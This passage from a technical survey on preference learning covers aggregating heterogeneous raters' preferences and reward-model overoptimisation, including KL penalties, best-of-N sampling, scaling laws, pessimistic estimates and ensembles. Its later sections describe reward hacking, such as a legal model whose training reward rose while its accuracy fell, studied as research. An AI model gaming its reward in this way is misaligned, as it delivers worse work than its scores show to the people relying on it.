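A developer who wants only the average reward doesn't need to know every group, but needs several labels from each person. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many. The obvious method estimates each person's reward difference from their repeated answers, clips it to the range of possible values, and averages the estimates. Clipping introduces a bias that shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of repeats. If the smallest difference in average reward is Δ, the method needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats per person, and adding more people doesn't reduce that number.

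A better estimate for someone who picks A in w of d repeats is

H(w) − H(d − w), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

Its bias shrinks exponentially with the number of repeats, so it needs only on the order of log(1/Δ) of them, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do fundamentally better. It is still slow when differences in reward are large. In the 60–40 example, the average of these estimates favours A until each person has answered nine times, then favours B. People who remember their answers can't supply nine independent ones, and real datasets have far fewer answers per person. An early release from LM Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

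Shirali and colleagues use just two labels per person to estimate how much the reward difference varies between people, which gives them an approximate correction. They also give an exact method for training the policy directly, which requires a label from every group on every question and uses only the unanimous ones. If one group prefers A by 2 and an equally large group prefers B by 6, their labels agree only 12% of the time, but when they do, they favour B 98% of the time, which correctly reflects the average. The method removes the bias but discards the other 88% of questions. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any exact method of this type must ignore every question on which the groups disagree.

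In their test on a language model with three simulated groups, the exact method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, they redrew the labels for each question until the groups agreed, and this comparison doesn't count the labels they discarded.

Even when the only data are anonymous comparisons, the choice of training method affects the worst case. Halpern and colleagues compare the best possible average reward with the average a method achieves, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a large inverse temperature β. The best possible average can be about β times the Borda winner's average, or more. Nash learning from human feedback, described in the previous section, limits this ratio to about β/2, and no method can guarantee a smaller ratio from one comparison per person.

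### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. One version uses the Gaussian model described earlier, and another divides the probability among a fixed list of reward values. The spread represents disagreement or other influences missing from the data, so it doesn't disappear as labels accumulate.

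They tried it on HH-RLHF, where some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. In the Gaussian version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in reward when the model learned from the helpfulness labels alone, 77% with the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% with both. The drop correctly indicated that the combined labels followed conflicting standards.

The researchers then scored answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. The version with a fixed list of values preferred it 32% of the time when they used its average score, but 13% when they used a pessimistic score near the bottom of each answer's range. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

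The method needs no rater identities because it assumes the form of the distribution, but that assumption is also its main source of bias. It treats each answer's reward as varying independently, so a developer can't use it to learn which people would like which answer.

### Whose preferences should count

Finding the distribution of rewards in a population is a statistical problem, and better questions can help solve it. But a developer who knew every person's reward function would still have to decide how to handle the disagreement, and reasonable rules for doing so give different results in the 60–40 example.

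| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Borda count or majority vote | A |
| Highest average reward | B |
| Smallest loss for whoever loses most | B |
| Follow one person chosen at random | A 60% of the time, B 40% |
| Personalise | A for 60% of people, B for 40% |

The developer must first choose which population the raters should represent. If the two groups were equally large, A would get only 44% of the vote, so hiring different raters can reverse the result. Statisticians can reweight a sample to match a target population, but the developer still has to decide whether that target should be current users, all citizens or the people the answers affect.

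Comparing the strength of different people's preferences also requires a judgement. The minority's preference of 6 is measured relative to the randomness of their choices. If they are simply three times as careful as the majority, their preference is also 2 on the majority's scale, and A is better on average by 0.4. Calibration tasks could measure how careful each group is, but no experiment can establish that a unit of reward matters equally to two people.

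The case for the average goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that a social preference must be a weighted sum of individual preferences if it satisfies the axioms of expected utility and is indifferent whenever every individual is (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*). Shirali and colleagues add a practical argument. Comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards changes no labels, but it can change which group is worst off. It raises every answer's average by the same amount, so the best answer on average stays the same. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights by default, but they call the choice a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

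Critics object that maximising the average lets large gains for some people outweigh serious losses for others. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest loss that any group suffers compared with its own best policy. The free constant cancels because a loss is a difference between two rewards. In their test on survey answers from four countries, this method's largest loss was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single model trained on the pooled labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise the average while limiting the harm to any person or group.

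Raters may also misreport their preferences to influence the outcome. Under Borda count, someone who wants A to win can help it by voting against its strongest rival in every comparison, whatever they really think. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a randomly chosen person's preferences removes any reason to misreport. But this method ignores how strongly people feel, so it would still give the 40% their much less preferred answer most of the time.

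Supporters of pluralism suggest that a chatbot could present several views, or give different answers in proportion to the support each has, rather than settle on one. Personalisation goes further and gives each user what that user prefers. Halpern and colleagues warn that this can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and some researchers want to limit it for that reason. Shirali and colleagues think a single policy may be better where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Personalisation suits choices that affect only the user, such as the length of a summary, but it can't resolve a dispute about whether a chatbot should help one person do something that harms another.

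## What optimisation does with the remaining uncertainty

Errors in a reward model matter more when a policy is trained on it than they did on the raters' comparisons, because training searches for outputs with a high predicted reward. It finds outputs that are good and outputs that the reward model overrates. Badly overrated outputs tend to be unlike anything the raters compared, since no label corrected the model on such outputs. Researchers call it overoptimisation when further training raises the predicted reward but lowers the true one.

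### A rare output that scores too well

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. The starting policy gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2%. The answers' true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. If only the third answer has this feature, at full strength, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest.

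If the developer tests the reward model on pairs of different answers from the starting policy, it ranks 92% of the pairs correctly, because nearly all of them consist of the first two answers. But a policy that always gives the answer the reward model scores highest will give the worst answer every time.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves general results of this kind about a policy's regret, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible. A low enough average error in the reward model on the training distribution guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, some realistic training distributions allow a reward model to have that error and still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises departures from the starting policy.

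The average error can be low even when the error on a rare output is large, as it was for rare features such as citations. If an output accounts for one in 10,000 training examples and the model overrates it by 10, this adds only 0.001 to the average error. To be sure that the model doesn't overrate any output that rare by even 1, the developer would need an average error below 0.0001.

Test accuracy also doesn't measure how much scores differ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can improve a policy much more slowly than a less accurate one if the more accurate model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the starting policy usually produces.

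### The KL penalty

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀ is λ times the KL divergence of the trained policy π from it:

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sum covers every possible answer y to the prompt. The KL divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed. Giving a single answer every time costs ln(1/q), where q is the probability that the starting policy gave it. That is 0.7 for an answer with a probability of 49%, 3.9 for one with 2%, and 13.8 for one in a million. A rare answer therefore needs a large advantage in predicted reward to be worth the cost.

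In the example with three answers, the best policy for each penalty is as follows.

| Penalty weight λ | KL divergence | How often the policy gives the worst answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The score keeps rising as the penalty weakens, but true quality peaks near λ = 0.1. A developer who sees only the score can't tell where the peak is.

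The KL penalty offers little protection if extreme errors are too common, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the chance that an output scores above t is 1/t², so one output in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 0.5% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 5 or more at a KL divergence of 0.04, but its true quality hardly changes. If scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 5 would require a KL divergence of at least 12.5.

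The first distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no gain in true reward. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit.

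"Catastrophic Goodhart" reports that one public reward model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. But the paper argues that real errors are probably not independent of quality, so the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF works.

### Choosing the best of N answers

A developer can also optimise without training, by using the reward model as the judge in best-of-N sampling. The KL divergence of this procedure is ln N − (N − 1)/N. Suppose the true rewards of a model's answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true reward of an answer with predicted reward x, which in this case is

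x × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of error) = x/2.

| N | KL divergence | Predicted reward of the chosen answer | True reward | True reward with a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −0.4 |

Evenly spread noise makes the developer too optimistic, but true reward still rises with N. The last column adds a flaw in which one answer in 1,000 has a true reward of −2 but always gets the top score. The chance that a set includes such an answer is 2% for 16 answers and 63% for 1,000.

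A decline therefore requires errors that favour bad outputs at the top of the range. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an imperfect reward model can also lead to steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery.

### How much gain the labels can support

The best possible gain depends on the number of labels as well as the KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that the average gain in true reward over the starting policy is at most

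σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, and p is the probability that a given response suits a given prompt. The theorem assumes that

- the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from one normal distribution;
- the developer chooses the comparisons without knowing the rewards or the prompts to come;
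- the starting policy picks responses without regard to their reward;
- raters either make no mistakes or follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The K in the formula limits any policy, however many labels the developer has. The other term comes from counting the responses in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The developer knows nothing about responses outside the comparisons, so the best strategy is to pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, and here m = 2pM. The table shows the limit when 1% of responses suit each prompt (p = 0.01).

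| Comparisons | KL divergence at which the limit stops rising | Largest gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 |

Collecting a thousand times as many labels less than doubles the possible gain. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a reward model that come within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and M are large. The dataset contains comparisons of every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses.

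In the theorem's construction, the reward model scores each response by its posterior mean, so the average true reward of any policy equals its average predicted reward. More optimisation therefore can't reduce average true reward, so the theorem doesn't predict overoptimisation. But the equality requires the right prior and the right choice model, neither of which a real reward model has.

The independence assumption is also strong, because under it a label carries no information about similar responses. In the two-feature example, a few hundred labels on the right questions determine both weights well enough to rank answers that nobody compared. A reward model that generalises well could therefore exceed the limit.

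To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of raters and fitted reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to its labels. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N sampling reached with N up to 8,192. For the smallest model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and a curve in √M explained 80.3%. The gain clearly grows slowly, but the first two curves fit this model about equally well. With the larger models and error-free labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better.

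They increased the number of labels by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation in 2022. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, generated 100,000 comparisons with it, and fitted reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the labels. As they optimised against these models, the predicted reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward was close to

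d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true reward peaked at a larger d and reached a higher value.

Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, whereas training on the same ones four times made no difference. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

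Gao and colleagues also worked out what the formula implies if the developer collects fresh labels during training. Suppose the developer divides the distance d into k equal stages and, before each stage, refits the reward model to labels on the current policy's outputs. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, true reward is βd ln k higher than without refitting. The new labels cover the outputs that training has made common. They did not test this prediction. Their true reward was another model, so the experiments don't measure any mismatch between raters' labels and what people really want.

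The same pattern appears when developers train a policy directly on the labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation persists across training methods and model sizes.

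The decline can begin early in training. *Better Call Reward* (October 2026) trained a legal reasoning model for 476 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

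### New policies trained on old rewards

A policy can perform well even if the reward model used to train it is flawed. Christiano and colleagues train the policy and the reward model together, while raters keep comparing the policy's latest behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

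In one experiment, simulated raters compared clips of a running robot. Giving the original policy eight times as much training, with the same number of labels, improved it but worsened new policies trained on the learned reward. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the better-trained policy produced mostly good clips, so the labels held little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new policy needs that information because it starts out behaving badly.

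In a simpler environment with two rooms, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely entered the outer room, so the labels hardly constrained the rewards there, and some reward models assigned spuriously high values to parts of it. Many of the new policies did much worse than the originals, and some earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original.

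### Pessimistic estimates

The KL penalty depends on how often the starting policy gave an answer, which is only a rough guide to how much the labels reveal about it. A pessimistic estimate uses the labels' coverage directly, by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each predicted reward. For a linear reward, Zhu and colleagues score an answer A by

ŵ·u − c √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u), where u = φ(A) − v.

As before, ŵ is the maximum likelihood estimate and Σ summarises the feature differences that raters compared. The list v holds the features of a reference answer, and c shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. If Σ has no inverse, a small constant is added to its diagonal.

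They prove that pessimism can succeed where the plain estimate fails, using four possible actions.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

One of the n questions asks the rater to compare actions 2 and 3, and the rest compare actions 1 and 2. Action 2 beats action 3 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a large positive weight, and the policy chooses action 1 or 2, which loses at least 1 compared with action 4. The average loss is therefore at least 0.26, however many times the rater compares actions 1 and 2.

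With action 3 as the reference, the pessimistic estimate deducts a lot from actions 1 and 2, because only one label connects them to action 3. Action 4 differs from action 3 by the same feature that separates action 1 from action 2, so the labels measure the gap between actions 3 and 4 well. The policy's loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. More generally, the guarantee requires the labels to cover the answers a good policy would give, but not every bad answer.

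Pessimism can also prevent a policy from giving the best answers. In the two-feature example, after 100 labels of the original kind, the reward difference between an accurate long answer and an inaccurate short one has a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Subtracting two standard deviations gives −2.8, so the policy avoids the accurate long answer, even though the rater would usually prefer it.

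### Ensembles and variance penalties

The formula above can't be used directly with a neural reward model. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models and measure how much their scores vary. The spread in a Gaussian reward model is not a substitute, because penalising it favours uncontroversial answers over well-tested ones.

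In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used a larger reward model in place of the raters, as Gao and colleagues did, and flipped 25% of the labels in some tests.

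With best-of-N sampling and N up to 12,500, using an ensemble's lowest score or penalising its variance did not lead to any overoptimisation, but using its plain mean did when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model. With reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance-penalty methods still needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as heavy, which noticeably reduced performance.

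Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for the same answer varied widely. They then multiplied the usual penalty on each answer by the variance of its score, so that favouring uncertain answers is penalised more heavily. Of the 80 GPT-2 policies they trained with the usual penalty, 29% did worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of the 80 they trained with the new one. Average true reward did not differ significantly between the two groups. In six tests with larger models, the new penalty reduced the share of policies that did worse than the starting model by 5 to 29 percentage points.

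In those six tests, language models, rather than an ensemble, supplied a range for each score. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the penalty 33 times as heavy as the ordinary one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from staying closer to the starting model. An ordinary penalty of the same average strength would have been a fairer comparison.

Banerjee and colleagues also state that the best policy under their penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(R/(βσ²)), where R is the estimated reward, σ² its variance and β the penalty's weight. This can't be right, because it depends on the constant that comparisons leave free. Take two answers that start out equally likely, both with an estimated reward of 2 and with variances of 1 and 4. With β = 1, the formula gives the more certain answer 82% of the time. Subtracting 4 from both rewards changes no comparison,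 but the formula then gives the more certain answer only 18% of the time. The correct factor is

exp((R − ν)/(βσ²) − 1),

where ν is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant to every reward raises ν by the same amount, so the policy stays the same. The error doesn't affect the experiments, which used the penalty itself and not the formula.

### Errors that every member shares

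An ensemble can detect only errors on which its members differ. Suppose five reward models all overrate an answer by 2, and each adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the independent part to 0.45, but the shared error stays at 2 however many models are averaged. The variance between members is about 1, the same as for an answer with no shared error, so a variance penalty lowers both answers' scores by about the same amount. Taking the lowest of the five scores also lowers both equally, by about 1.2 on average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement carries no information about an error common to all members.

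The two-feature example shows how such errors arise. Members that all start training from weights of (0, 0) end at the same weights, so they agree almost perfectly on the question that nobody asked, and all of them are wrong. If their starting weights came from the normal prior used earlier, their spread on this question would match the posterior standard deviation of 1.41, showing that the labels did not determine the answer.

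The ensemble members in Coste and colleagues' experiments shared a pretrained model and differed only in the last layer's starting weights and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the pretraining seed and found that more diverse ensembles worked better, but their members still shared some errors.

New comparisons between the policy's own outputs can correct a shared error caused by missing questions, but not one caused by the raters, such as the extra credit that hurried raters give to longer answers.
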